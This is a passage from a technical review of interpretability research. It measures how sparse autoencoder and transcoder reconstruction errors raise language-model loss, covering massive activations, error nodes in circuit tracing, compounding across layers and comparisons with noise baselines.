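The pattern reversed on the Children's Book Test, in which the model reads 20 sentences of a story and fills in a missing noun in the next one. GPT-2 small answered 41.9 per cent of 1,000 questions correctly. Replacing an early layer reduced accuracy to about zero, while replacing a later layer reduced it by about a third. The passages are long compared with the 128 tokens used in training, so the result fits the position-by-position measurements. Neither benchmark alone is therefore enough to determine which layers of GPT-2 small tolerate a splice best.

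### One layer's error in a later SAE

Anders also tested how the error from one splice affects SAEs at later layers. Anders replaced the activations at one layer with their reconstruction and let the model compute the later layers from it. Each later layer's SAE then reconstructed the altered activations, but its output didn't go back into the model. Anders compared each SAE's performance with its performance when no earlier layer had been replaced, averaging over the first 100 tokens to avoid the problem with long passages.

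Splicing in an SAE at an early layer tended to increase the squared error of later SAEs. The layer 9 SAE reconstructed poorly whichever earlier layer had been replaced, and the layer 3 SAE was especially sensitive to a splice at layer 2. Most splices also increased the number of active latents in later SAEs. They usually made later activations modestly smaller, but a splice at layer 0 made them larger. Anders was reluctant to interpret these patterns, but suggested that layer 9 might perform some function that the earlier SAEs all fail to capture. At a minimum, the errors are still present at the next SAE, so the loss increase from one splice may be a poor guide to the increase from several.

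### GPT-4

Gao and colleagues trained their largest SAE on activations five sixths of the way through GPT-4, using passages of 64 tokens. It had more than 600 times as many latents as one of Bloom's, but replacing the activations with its reconstructions still raised GPT-4's loss to that of a model trained with a tenth of the compute. Even a very large dictionary therefore didn't make the increase in loss negligible. This SAE may still have reconstructed activations at least as well as Bloom's, because for a strong model even a small increase in nats corresponds to a large reduction in training compute.

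### Nine models and their massive activations

Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, measured the effect of splicing in nine open models under the same conditions. They trained TopK SAEs with 64 active latents on the residual stream in the middle of each model, using five million tokens of Wikipedia text in passages of up to 128 tokens. Each SAE had four times as many latents as the activation has entries. Splicing raised the loss by 0.08 to 0.24 nats, and so raised perplexity by 8 to 27 per cent.

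Their GPT-2 SAE reconstructs the residual stream at the same place as Bloom's layer 7 SAE. It has an eighth as many latents and seven more active per token, but its loss gap is 0.08 nats, compared with about 0.15 for Bloom's. TopK avoids shrinkage, which may explain some of the difference. The teams also used different text, so this isn't a clean measure of progress.

Delisle and Tan are mainly concerned that FVU can be very misleading. In many language models, a few tokens, often including the first in a passage, have enormous values, called massive activations, in a few entries of the residual stream. Attention heads attend heavily to these tokens, so later layers depend on them. Because these values are so large, most of the variance in the activations lies along a single direction, the first principal component (PC1). Its share of the variance, $w_1$, ranged from 69 per cent in Gemma-2-9B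 to 99.9 per cent in Qwen-2.5-7B.

FVU is an average over directions, weighted by variance, so it splits into two parts:

$$\text{FVU} = w_1\,\text{FVU}_{\text{PC1}} + (1 - w_1)\,\text{FVU}_{\text{rest}}.$$

The SAEs reconstructed PC1 almost perfectly, so the first term is close to zero. For Qwen, the second term is 0.00112 × 0.330, or about 0.0004. The SAE therefore explains 99.96 per cent of the total variance but misses 33 per cent of the variance outside PC1.

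To see what PC1 does to training, the authors built a bypass around the SAE. Let $\mu$ be the average activation and $v$ the unit vector along PC1. The bypass works as follows:

1. Calculate how far the activation extends along PC1, $c = v^{\top}(x - \mu)$.
2. Remove that part and train the SAE on what remains, $x - \mu - c\,v$.
3. When splicing, add $\mu + c\,v$ back to the SAE's output.

The language model still receives its exact massive activations, but the SAE no longer has to reconstruct them. The table gives results without and with the bypass. The FVU columns are for the standard SAE.

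| Model | Original loss (nats) | FVU (%) | FVU outside PC1 (%) | Loss gap (nats) | Loss gap with bypass (nats) | Reduction (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 3.96 | 0.44 | 14.1 | 0.081 | 0.074 | 8.3 |
| Pythia-70M | 4.54 | 2.04 | 11.3 | 0.176 | 0.175 | 0.6 |
| Pythia-160M | 3.95 | 1.03 | 14.9 | 0.159 | 0.147 | 7.8 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 3.19 | 0.86 | 22.7 | 0.108 | 0.097 | 10.4 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 2.97 | 1.28 | 28.4 | 0.238 | 0.213 | 10.6 |
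| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.73 | 0.83 | 25.5 | 0.089 | 0.086 | 3.2 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 2.51 | 0.04 | 33.0 | 0.115 | 0.065 | 43.8 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 3.11 | 4.67 | 20.8 | 0.089 | 0.084 | 4.7 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2.88 | 6.67 | 21.7 | 0.080 | 0.078 | 2.8 |

FVU predicts the loss gap poorly across these models. Gemma-2-9B has 180 times Qwen's FVU but a smaller gap. The rank correlation between the loss gap and FVU is about −0.1, or about 0.15 using only the FVU outside PC1. With nine models, neither figure is distinguishable from zero. Squared error is a better predictor within one model. When Delisle and Tan trained three kinds of JumpReLU SAE on GPT-2, the FVU outside PC1 was 16.3, 14.0 and 12.0 per cent, and the spliced loss fell in the same order, from 4.126 to 4.099 and 4.086 nats. However, the more accurate SAEs also had more active latents.

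An SAE may use many latents to reconstruct the PC1 component, even though a single latent pointing along PC1 could do it. TopK limits the number of active latents but doesn't penalise their size, so a group of latents that each point partly along PC1 can do equally well if their other components cancel. Suppose two latents point 60 degrees to either side of PC1. To reconstruct a component of length 10, each needs a value of 10, which contributes 5 along PC1 and 8.7 sideways, and the sideways parts cancel. On tokens with massive activations in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen, the standard SAE used about 63 of its 64 active latents in this way, which left almost none for anything else. The Qwen SAE also used 27 of them this way on ordinary tokens, compared with about three in GPT-2, which probably explains why Qwen gained so much more from the bypass.

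These groups of latents also distort the results when researchers remove one latent at a time and use the loss to find out which matter most. If we remove one latent from the pair above, its partner's sideways component of 8.7 no longer cancels, and the model receives an error unrelated to any concept. Delisle and Tan found that removing a single latent could raise GPT-2's perplexity by 17 per cent. But a latent with such a large effect may be an accident of training. In the five most affected models, about 47 of the 50 latents with the largest effects had no counterpart when Delisle and Tan retrained the SAE from a different random start, whereas with the bypass most of the top 50 did.

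In seven of the nine models, the bypass reduced the loss gap by a larger percentage than it reduced the squared error outside PC1. For GPT-2, the reductions were 8.3 and 2.2 per cent. The bypass seems to remove errors that raise the loss more than average, perhaps because so many attention heads attend to the tokens with massive activations. The loss gaps come from one training run per model and about 18,000 predictions each, so the 0.6 per cent reduction for Pythia-70M means little. The bypass also passes along one more number than the standard SAE. When Delisle and Tan compensated by allowing it only 63 latents, it kept 99 per cent of its improvement in squared error on Qwen, but only 68 to 80 per cent on the three other models they checked. They didn't repeat this check for the loss gap.

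The same distortion affects some publicly released SAE collections. For each collection, Delisle and Tan compared the FVU outside PC1 with the total FVU. The median ratio was 2.1 for Gemma Scope 2, which Google released in 2025, and 99 for Qwen Scope. It was below 1.1 for the original Gemma Scope, Llama Scope and OpenAI's SAEs for GPT-2. Much of the difference comes from how the data were prepared. OpenAI's SAEs rescale every activation to a common size before encoding it, and one of them had a ratio of 1.03 on the rescaled activations but 10.9 on the original ones. The developers of Qwen Scope excluded extreme activations from training, and when Delisle and Tan also removed about 0.8 per cent of activations from the test, the ratio fell to about 1.03. An FVU is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which tokens and what scale it refers to.

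A splice measures the combined effect of all the errors in a reconstruction, so it can't identify the cause of the damage on its own. Anders considered explanations including poor training, too few active latents, and information too dense for a sparse code to capture, any of which could produce the same gap of 0.1 nats. The bypass helps narrow down the cause because it changes how one known component is handled while keeping the same sparsity limit for the rest. It removes 0.05 nats of the 0.115-nat gap in Qwen. In the other eight models, at least 89 per cent of the loss gap remains, so most of the damage there must come from something other than the difficulty of reconstructing PC1.

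## Loss and error with many layers replaced

Splicing at one layer tests one SAE, but researchers usually explain how a model arrives at an answer by looking for a circuit, a set of components and connections across several layers that together carry out a task. To describe the circuit in terms of latents, they have to decompose the activations at every layer it passes through, and each decomposition has its own reconstruction error. The loss gap for a single layer therefore tends to understate how much of the model's behaviour the whole description misses.

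### Adding up the gaps

If splicing in an SAE at any one of a model's twelve layers adds 0.1 nats to the loss, and these increases simply add up, splicing in SAEs at all twelve would add 1.2 nats and multiply perplexity by about 3.3. The increases can be larger. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, trained 19 SAEs on Pythia-70M, one for the embeddings and one each for the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream in all six layers. Spliced in one at a time, the residual stream SAEs raised the loss by 0.24 to 0.58 nats, even though each recovered at least 92 per cent of the loss. These six increases add up to 2.85 nats, which would multiply perplexity by 17.

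Additivity is only an assumption, however. The quadratic approximation to KL divergence gives one condition under which it holds. Let $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$ be the changes that two splices, each made alone, cause in the final residual stream. If the errors are small and the second SAE makes the same error as it would alone, the two splices together cause a change of $\delta_1 + \delta_2$, and

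$$D_{\text{KL}} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\delta_1^{\top}F\delta_1 + \tfrac{1}{2}\delta_2^{\top}F\delta_2 + \delta_1^{\top}F\delta_2.$$

The first two terms are the separate divergences. If the errors are unrelated, the last term averages to zero, so the total divergence is on average the sum of the two. If the two changes are identical, the total is four times the divergence from one splice, rather than twice, and if they are opposite, they cancel.

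When SAE reconstructions replace activations at two layers, the second SAE receives activations that the first has altered. Information that both SAEs would have missed can be lost only once, which reduces the total loss. But the altered activations differ from the second SAE's training data, and in Anders's propagation test, replacing activations at an early layer tended to increase the squared error of later SAEs. The combined effect therefore has to be measured.

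### Replacing every MLP

The best-known measurement uses transcoders instead of SAEs. MLPs make it hard to trace a circuit through SAE latents, because a latent typically combines many neurons, each with its own non-linearity. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda explored transcoders as a solution. Like an SAE, a transcoder has a wide layer of sparsely active latents, but it predicts an MLP's output from the MLP's input, so it can replace the MLP.

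Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its latents reads from the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. If $x^{\ell}$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$, the latents $a^{\ell}$ and the predicted MLP output $\hat{y}^{\ell}$ are

$$a^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\,x^{\ell}), \qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\,a^{\ell'}.$$

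Training minimises the squared error of $\hat{y}^{\ell}$, summed over all layers, plus a sparsity penalty. Anthropic trained cross-layer transcoders on a small 18-layer model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of its commercial models.

Substituting the transcoder for all the MLPs gives what they call a replacement model. It processes a text as follows.

1. Compute attention as usual.
2. At each layer, feed the current residual stream to the transcoder's encoder.
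3. Use $\hat{y}^{\ell}$ in place of the MLP's output and continue to the next layer.

Each transcoder after the first receives a residual stream that already contains errors from earlier replacements. It was trained only on the original model's activations, which don't contain these errors.

The largest transcoder for the 18-layer model had 10 million latents, an average of 88 active per token, and a normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5 per cent. With it in place, the replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's on 50 per cent of a varied set of prompts. Larger transcoders produced matches more often, and cross-layer transcoders did better than separate transcoders for each layer. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, still gives a match rate of about 50 per cent for full replacement.

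A small error at each layer could produce this result. The model's first layer has no MLP, so the transcoder replaces 17 MLPs. If each replacement independently had a 4 per cent chance of changing the top token, about half of the top tokens would be unchanged after all 17. Real errors aren't independent, so this is only a rough illustration.

Agreement also depends on the choice of prompts. Ameisen and colleagues kept only those that the original model answered correctly with less than 80 per cent confidence, which excludes easy tokens that almost any replacement would get right. Agreement can be much higher on narrower tests. In *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026), the replacement for a 0.6-billion-parameter model matched the original's top token 98.7 per cent of the time on prompts from the tasks under study. Top-token agreement cannot be converted into a loss gap, since the top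 token may stay the same while its probability falls sharply. Replacing only the MLPs is a more lenient test than replacing the residual stream, as it is at a single layer.

### Error nodes

Because full replacement changes the model's behaviour so much, circuit researchers usually add the reconstruction error back. Marks and colleagues treat every latent as a node in a graph of the model's computation, and add an error node carrying $x - \hat{x}$ for each token at each place with an SAE. The reconstruction and error add up to exactly $x$, so the model's output doesn't change and the loss gap is always zero. This would be true even of an SAE that always output zero, because the error node would carry the entire activation. The important measure is therefore how much of the model's behaviour depends on the error nodes.

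To find out which nodes matter, Marks and colleagues used pairs of prompts such as "The teacher" and "The teachers". Their metric $m$ is the log-probability of "are" minus that of "is". They run the model on the first prompt, give one node the value it has on the second, and see how much $m$ changes. Doing this separately for every latent would take too long, so they estimate the change from the gradient:

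$$\text{effect of node } a \approx \nabla_a m \cdot (a_{\text{second}} - a_{\text{first}}).$$

For better accuracy, their main experiments combine gradients from ten points between the two values. The nodes with large effects form the circuit $C$. To test it, they set every node outside $C$ to its average value and calculate

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)},$$

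where $M$ is the full model and $\varnothing$ is the model with every node set to its average. A score of 1 means that the circuit alone performs as well as the full model.

On subject–verb agreement, an SAE circuit of fewer than 100 nodes accounted for most of Pythia-70M's performance, while it took about 1,500 neurons to account for half. But this comparison favours the SAE circuits, because a single error node can carry a vector with 512 entries. Marks and colleagues therefore repeated the test without error nodes. Removing the residual stream errors severely disrupted the model and limited the faithfulness that any circuit could reach, whereas removing the MLP and attention errors did less harm. The single-layer loss gaps are also largest for the residual stream, at up to 0.58 nats, compared with at most 0.15 for MLPs and 0.05 for attention. In all three places, the errors make up only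 1 to 15 per cent of the variance in the activations.

The circuit they interpreted by hand, for sentences with a relative clause between subject and verb, was even smaller, with 86 nodes, some of them error nodes. Its faithfulness was 0.21, so about four fifths of the performance depended on nodes outside it. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) concludes that the interpretable part of the circuit depends on "an uninterpreted remainder". But the error nodes can't do the task by themselves, because removing just a few of the circuit's nodes from the full model eliminated its performance even when all the error nodes stayed in place.

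*What is the functional role of SAE errors* describes a similar experiment on the larger Gemma-2 2B, again with sentences containing a relative clause. Removing the residual stream errors destroyed the model's performance, but restoring a small group of latents in the middle-to-late layers brought it back. On this task, the errors seem to matter mainly because the model uses them to compute later latents. The SAEs capture those latents, but the circuit can't fully explain how the model computes them.

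The same experiment showed a weakness in the faithfulness score. When the full model makes the right verb only slightly more likely than the wrong one, the denominator is close to zero and the score can take almost any value. If $m(\varnothing)$ is 0.9, $m(M)$ is 1.0 and $m(C)$ is 1.5, the faithfulness is 6. On all 50,538 prompts, a circuit of about 1,000 nodes had an average faithfulness of 0.83. On the 16,433 prompts where the model made the right verb much more likely, the average was 0.53. The circuit worked well on about half of these prompts and failed almost completely on the others, so few of them had a faithfulness near the average. The post's circuits came from a different approximation, so this doesn't show that the scores of Marks and colleagues are too high.

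### Exact on one prompt

Ameisen and colleagues use error nodes to build a "local replacement model" for a single prompt. They run the original model on the prompt and record its attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on every other, and its normalisation denominators. They then hold both fixed, replace the MLPs with the transcoder, and add back the difference between the true and predicted MLP output at every token and layer. All activations and outputs now match the original model's exactly. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) notes that this construction matches the original only on the given input, because the error terms are specific to it.

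Holding attention and normalisation fixed makes the influence of one latent on another linear. The input to each latent is then a sum of contributions from earlier latents, token embeddings and error nodes, and an attribution graph shows these contributions. Error nodes contribute to later nodes but have no inputs in the graph. The graph also leaves out how the model computed its attention patterns. For a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph showed that the model had copied the letter of the correct option, but not how the model had identified 1945 as correct.

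A local replacement model can produce the same outputs as the original model without using the same mechanisms. Ameisen and colleagues made the same change to the activations in both models and compared the effects. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would mean the same direction) and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. The discrepancies grew substantially over further layers. The error nodes therefore prevent errors from compounding on the original prompt, but errors compound again when a researcher intervenes on the model.

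### How much influence comes from errors

Two scores measure how much an attribution graph depends on error nodes. The completeness score is the share of the nodes' inputs that comes from latents and token embeddings instead of error nodes, with more weight on nodes that influence the output more. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that can be traced back to the input tokens.

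The replacement score falls faster than the completeness score because errors compound along a path. Suppose a chain leads from a token to the output in five steps, and at each step 90 per cent of the input comes from the previous node and 10 per cent from an error node. The completeness score is 0.90, but only $0.9^5 = 0.59$ of the influence on the output comes from the token.

Two follow-ups report both scores. *CLT-Forge* (2026) presents an open software library for training cross-layer transcoders and tests it on GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B. In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained several designs on Qwen3-8B-Base, which has 36 layers. The figures for Ameisen and colleagues come from a single example prompt, except for the reconstruction error, which is an average over text.

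| Study | Model | Reconstruction error (%) | Completeness | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ameisen and colleagues, cross-layer | 18-layer model | 11.5 | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Ameisen and colleagues, per-layer | 18-layer model | – | 0.78 | 0.37 |
| *CLT-Forge* | GPT-2, Llama-3.2-1B | 20–30 | 0.95 | 0.8 |
| Zhuo and colleagues | Qwen3-8B-Base | 27–32 | 0.89–0.90 | 0.58–0.62 |

The rows come from different models and prompts, so they can't be used to rank the methods. The first two rows are comparable, though, and they show how much path length matters. The cross-layer and per-layer transcoders had nearly the same completeness scores but very different replacement scores. On another prompt, the average path from token to output was 2.3 steps with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with the per-layer ones. Raising each completeness score to the power of the corresponding path length gives 0.60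 and 0.40, close to the measured replacement scores of 0.61 and 0.37. The scores and path lengths come from different prompts, so the match may be partly luck.

Zhuo and colleagues found that, with ten active latents per layer, the unexplained variance was about 5 to 12 per cent in the first few layers, over 40 per cent in layers 15 to 19, and under 4 per cent in the last layer. Their own design keeps the total at 360 active latents but lets the layers compete for them on each token. Layer 16 received an average of 14 and the last layer fewer than one. This lowered the unexplained variance in layers 15 to 19 by 1.3 to 1.6 percentage points, but it rose in the last nine layers. The design had the highest scores of those they compared, though error nodes still accounted for nearly two fifths of the influence on the output. The variance figures exclude tokens with extremely large activations,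 nearly all of them the first token in a passage, so they don't cover the tokens that Delisle and Tan found so influential.

### Honest accounting or missing computation

Error nodes let researchers give a partial explanation without presenting it as complete. Without them, researchers would have to accept a model that behaves differently or credit the latents with effects they don't have. Marks and colleagues noticed that error nodes accounted for a smaller share of the effect in circuits from better SAEs, and suggested using this share to measure SAE quality.

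Partial explanations of a model can also be useful. Marks and colleagues trained a classifier on biographies of male professors and female nurses, so that gender predicted profession perfectly. They inspected the 67 latents in its circuit and removed 55 that seemed irrelevant to profession. On a balanced set of biographies, the classifier's accuracy rose from 62 to 88 per cent overall and from 24 to 76 per cent for the worst-affected group. To do this, they only needed to find enough of the latents that carried information about gender.

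Relying on error nodes is risky because the important step may be inside one. *What is the functional role of SAE errors* argues that opaque nodes defeat the purpose of looking for an interpretable circuit. Ameisen and colleagues studied a model's refusal of a malware request written in scrambled spelling and capital letters. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the team couldn't trace what had triggered the refusal. They suspect that the transcoder did poorly because the prompt was so unlike ordinary text. If so, error nodes will be most prominent on unusual inputs, which are often the ones safety researchers most want to understand. Short fine-tuning can shrink the errors on average, but it may not help with such inputs.

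A smaller share for error nodes doesn't guarantee a more faithful explanation either. *Cross layer transcoders are incentivized to learn unfaithful* tests cross-layer transcoders on a toy model whose circuits are known. The transcoders could replace a multi-step calculation with a sum of one-step calculations that gave the same output, and common sparsity penalties encouraged this. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge a similar risk. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", per-layer transcoders showed a path through seven successive Copenhagen latents, while the cross-layer transcoder reduced it to latents in the first layer. The shorter path is easier to read and leaves fewer places for errors to enter, but it omits a chain in which Copenhagen and Denmark latents appeared to reinforce each other. Some of the improvement in replacement score may therefore come from skipping steps that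 the model performs.

Using fewer SAEs is another way to limit compounding. *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuit Finding to Gemma 9B* places them in the residual stream only at intervals, and reports one circuit with 95 per cent faithfulness and fewer than 20 latents. This leaves the calculations between one SAE and the next unexplained. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) instead argues for circuits made of the model's own neurons, which need no error nodes because they leave nothing out of the activation. It claims that these circuits can be as sparse and faithful as those made of SAE latents, in contrast to what Marks and colleagues found in Pythia-70M. Neurons may still be harder to understand. Marks and colleagues asked people to rate the interpretability of the units most important for subject–verb agreement, and neurons averaged 30 out of 100 while SAE latents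 averaged 62.

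## Comparing autoencoder errors with other errors of the same size

Splicing measures how much an SAE's error raises the loss, but not whether a different error of the same size would have raised it as much. If SAE errors are no worse than others, researchers can reduce the damage by making them smaller, but if they are unusually harmful, their direction must be part of the problem, and further training on squared error may not fix it. Researchers test this by replacing an activation with other vectors that are as far from it as the SAE's reconstruction is. In March 2024, the first such comparison suggested that SAE errors were much worse than random ones. Six months later, a fairer comparison accounted for much of the difference.

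### A random point at the same distance

For *SAE reconstruction errors are empirically pathological*, Wes Gurnee ran GPT-2 small on 2 million tokens of text with Bloom's residual stream SAEs. The text came in passages of 128 tokens, the length Bloom had trained on, so the SAEs' failure on longer passages doesn't affect the results. For each activation $x$ with reconstruction $\hat{x}$, Gurnee measured the length of the error, $\epsilon = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert$, drew a random direction $u$ of length 1, and built

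$$x_{\epsilon} = x + \epsilon\,u.$$

The vectors $\hat{x}$ and $x_\epsilon$ are equally far from $x$, so they have the same squared error. But the SAE reconstructions produced a KL divergence 2.2 to 4.5 times as high as the random points, depending on the layer, and a loss gap two to four times as large. Squared error alone therefore doesn't determine how much a replacement changes the model's predictions. The whole distribution of KL divergences was higher for the SAEs, so the difference in averages wasn't due to a few extreme tokens.

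The difference was smaller for SAEs trained on the outputs of GPT-2's attention heads. Their reconstructions caused a KL divergence 0.9 to 1.7 times that of random noise of the same size. Gurnee had expected a smaller effect because these SAEs replace the output of a single block, not the whole residual stream.

### Shrinkage, compounding and chance

The harm comes from the reconstruction's direction, not its length. SAEs trained with an L1 penalty produce reconstructions that are too short, so Gurnee tested whether length explained the result. Shortening the true activation to the reconstruction's length, without changing its direction, gave a KL divergence of almost zero. Stretching the reconstruction to the true activation's length raised the KL divergence slightly.

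But shrinkage can also change the activation's direction. Suppose an activation consists of two perpendicular features with strengths 10 and 2, and the penalty reduces each by 1. The reconstruction has strengths 9 and 1, and the angle between it and the stronger feature falls from 11 to 6 degrees. Rescaling the whole vector can't restore the original angle. One commenter on the post, who had proposed fine-tuning SAEs to undo shrinkage, pointed out that correcting the overall length was similar to this method but not identical. The test rules out a uniform loss of length, but not the effect of weak latents losing a larger share of their value than strong ones.

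An SAE may also make similar errors on every token in a passage, which attention could add together, whereas independent random errors would partly cancel. Gurnee therefore replaced only the 32nd token in each of 16,000 passages and measured the effect on the predictions at that token and later ones. All the KL divergences were lower than before, but the SAE's was still more than twice the noise's at the 32nd and 33rd tokens, except at the 33rd token when the replacement was at layer 11.

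Gurnee tested how unusual the SAE's error was on individual tokens by drawing 500 random points for each of several activations at layer 6 and comparing their KL divergences with the SAE's. Many reconstructions had about the same KL divergence as the average random point, while many others had a far higher one. The average ratio of 2.2 to 4.5 therefore combines ordinary errors with very bad ones. A token with an unusually harmful error at one layer tended to have one at other layers too, but Gurnee found no obvious pattern in which tokens these were. Across all tokens, the size of the effect had no correlation with frequency, although the 20 worst tokens looked rare. Averages for rare tokens come from few examples, so some of them will be extreme by chance.

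In the comments on Gurnee's post, Logan Riggs reported a partial replication using the attention and MLP outputs of the first two layers of GPT-2 small and Pythia-70M. Riggs matched the noise to the reconstruction by cosine similarity to the activation instead of by distance from it. The two methods are nearly equivalent in a space with hundreds of dimensions, because a random direction is almost perpendicular to any given activation. Riggs's results differed from Gurnee's for the attention output of GPT-2's first layer, where random noise produced a very high KL divergence and the SAE reconstruction produced one of 0.46 nats.

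Riggs thought both results could be correct, because Riggs's SAE was less accurate and this layer was unusually sensitive to large perturbations. SAE errors might do less damage than noise when both are large and more when both are small. Riggs hadn't yet tested the residual stream, where Gurnee had found the largest differences.

### Why uniform noise does little harm

Gurnee suggested that random noise might be a poor baseline. Activations vary much more in some directions than in others, whereas $u$ is isotropic, meaning that it is equally likely to point in any direction. If half of the dimensions mostly don't affect a model's output, as in Gurnee's example, then on average half of the squared length of an isotropic error falls in those dimensions. For small errors, the KL divergence is roughly proportional to the squared length of the part that does affect the output. Isotropic noise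 would then increase the KL divergence about half as much as an SAE error of the same length that lay entirely in the dimensions that matter.

SAE errors should lie mostly in the directions the model uses. An error is the part of a real activation that the SAE failed to capture, plus any false content added by its latents, which were also learned from real activations. In the simplified example, the ratio would be 4.5 if the model used 22 per cent of its dimensions and was equally sensitive to each of those. Real models don't divide their dimensions so neatly, but the example shows that a ratio of this size can arise without any special defect in the SAE.

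Another commenter thought the result might even be evidence in favour of SAEs. On this account, later layers measure how far an activation extends along many feature directions. Features in superposition interfere with one another, so the layers need some form of error correction, such as setting small readings to zero. Suppose the cut-off is 0.3. An error of length 1, spread evenly over 100 perpendicular feature directions, changes each reading by only 0.1, and the cut-off removes all of it. An error of the same length along one feature direction changes that reading by 1, which is too large for the cut-off to remove. If an SAE had learned the right directions but misjudged how strongly each feature was active, its errors would lie along feature directions and do more harm than noise of the same size.

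Gurnee replied that under this theory, an SAE's error should always do much more harm than the random points. Many errors in the 500-draw experiment did not. The commenter acknowledged that the theory assumed an SAE with accurate decoder directions and inaccurate latent values, although training adjusts both at once.

### Activation plateaus

In *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, Heimersheim and Mendel (2024) tested two predictions of the error-correction theory. They ran GPT-2 small on ten-token passages, changed the last token's residual stream as it entered layer 1, and measured the effect on the model's predictions.

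The theory predicts, first, that small changes to a real activation have little effect. Heimersheim and Mendel drew artificial activations from a normal distribution with the same mean and covariance as the real ones, so that both kinds vary by the same amount in each direction. They rotated both kinds towards random targets. The model's predictions from real activations barely changed until the rotation reached about 40 degrees, while its predictions from artificial ones changed immediately. The insensitive region around a real activation is called an activation plateau.

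Some of this flatness may come from the choice of measure. KL divergence grows with the square of a small change, so its curve always starts flat. In *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024) found that the curve resembled a step even when they perturbed the activation just before the model converts it into probabilities, where no later layer could correct the error. So they instead measured the distance between the original and perturbed activations after the last layer. Real activations still had more pronounced plateaus than artificial ones on this measure.

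Plateaus aren't necessarily evidence for superposition. A commenter on Heimersheim and Mendel's post argued that any model that predicts well should give similar outputs for small variations on a familiar input, because the correct answer usually stays the same. The model isn't trained to do this for activations unlike those that occur in training. The reply was that the results still seemed to require some kind of error correction, even if the theory of superposition was wrong.

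Later studies examined how plateaus form. *Characterizing Stable Regions in the Residual Stream of LLMs* (Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) mapped two-dimensional slices of the residual stream and found that stable regions emerge during training and that their boundaries sharpen as training continues. *Activation Plateaus: Where and How They Emerge* (2025) moved gradually from one text's activation to another's in GPT-2 Large, using pairs such as "The house was big" and "The house was in". For some pairs, the output stayed close to the first text's, then switched abruptly to the second's. Each layer made the switch sharper. Holding the MLP outputs constant removed the plateaus, while holding the attention outputs constant made little difference.

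If layers correct errors gradually, fewer layers are left to correct an error that enters late, which may be one reason Bloom's layer 11 SAE raised the loss the most.

### A flaw in the comparison directions

The second prediction was that the model would be more sensitive to changes along feature directions. Heimersheim and Mendel had no list of true features, so they used the direction from one real activation to another. If each activation contains around a hundred features, this difference should involve only a couple of hundred features, out of the many thousands the model may represent. Moving towards another real activation changed the predictions sooner than moving towards an artificial one. Both had much more effect than isotropic noise.

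Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, found a problem with these directions. Let $r$ be the target activation. Moving a distance $\alpha$ from $x$ towards $r$ gives

$$x + \alpha\,\frac{r - x}{\lVert r - x \rVert} = (1 - t)\,x + t\,r, \qquad t = \frac{\alpha}{\lVert r - x \rVert}.$$

Moving the original activation $x$ one third of the way toward $r$ adds a third of $r$ but also removes a third of $x$, and the effect on the model may come mainly from that removal. In April 2024, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic found that removing an SAE latent affected a model much more than doubling it, although both change the activation by the same distance. Removing existing information seems to do more harm than adding to it.

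To avoid this problem, Lee and Heimersheim took the difference between two other activations and left $x$ intact. In the table, $r$ is a real activation from other text and $g$ is an artificial one with the same mean and covariance. Each direction is scaled to length 1 before use.

| Baseline | Direction | Subtracts the original activation? |
|---|---|---|
| Isotropic random | Uniformly random | No |
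| Cov-random difference | $g - x$ | Yes |
| Real difference | $r - x$ | Yes |
| Cov-random mixture | $g_1 - g_2$ | No |
| Real mixture | $r_1 - r_2$ | No |

The mixtures also have a theoretical justification. Suppose an activation is a fixed vector $b$ plus a sum of feature directions $d_i$ with strengths $f_i$. Then

$$r_1 - r_2 \approx \sum_i \big[f_i(r_1) - f_i(r_2)\big]\,d_i.$$

The fixed vector cancels, leaving only feature directions. But some of these have negative coefficients, and a "negative feature" may not correspond to anything in the model.

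Lee and Heimersheim perturbed the residual stream entering layer 6 of GPT-2 small at every token, using perturbation lengths from 0 to 101. Two real activations there are about 82 apart on average. The directions that subtract $x$ changed the predictions more than the corresponding mixtures did. The cov-random mixture had a considerably larger effect than isotropic noise, but the real mixture barely differed from the cov-random one. Because the advantage of real over artificial targets almost vanished, subtracting $x$ seems to have distorted the earlier result. Heimersheim later added a note to the 2024 post to express less confidence in its findings on sensitive directions.

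The close match between the two mixtures is expected for small perturbations, because the average KL divergence then depends only on the covariance of the perturbation. Both $g_1 - g_2$ and $r_1 - r_2$ have twice the covariance of the activations. Scaling every direction to length 1 makes the match only approximate. Differences between real and artificial directions would mainly show up for larger perturbations, or in quantities other than the average.

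### The corrected result

Lee and Heimersheim then repeated Gurnee's comparison with the new baselines and confirmed that SAE reconstructions changed the predictions far more than isotropic noise of the same length. At layer 6, most of the difference disappeared when they compared the reconstructions with the mixtures instead. The average KL divergence was nearly the same for the cov-random mixture as for SAEs with a range of L0 values, including Bloom's SAE and the ordinary SAEs that Braun and colleagues had trained.

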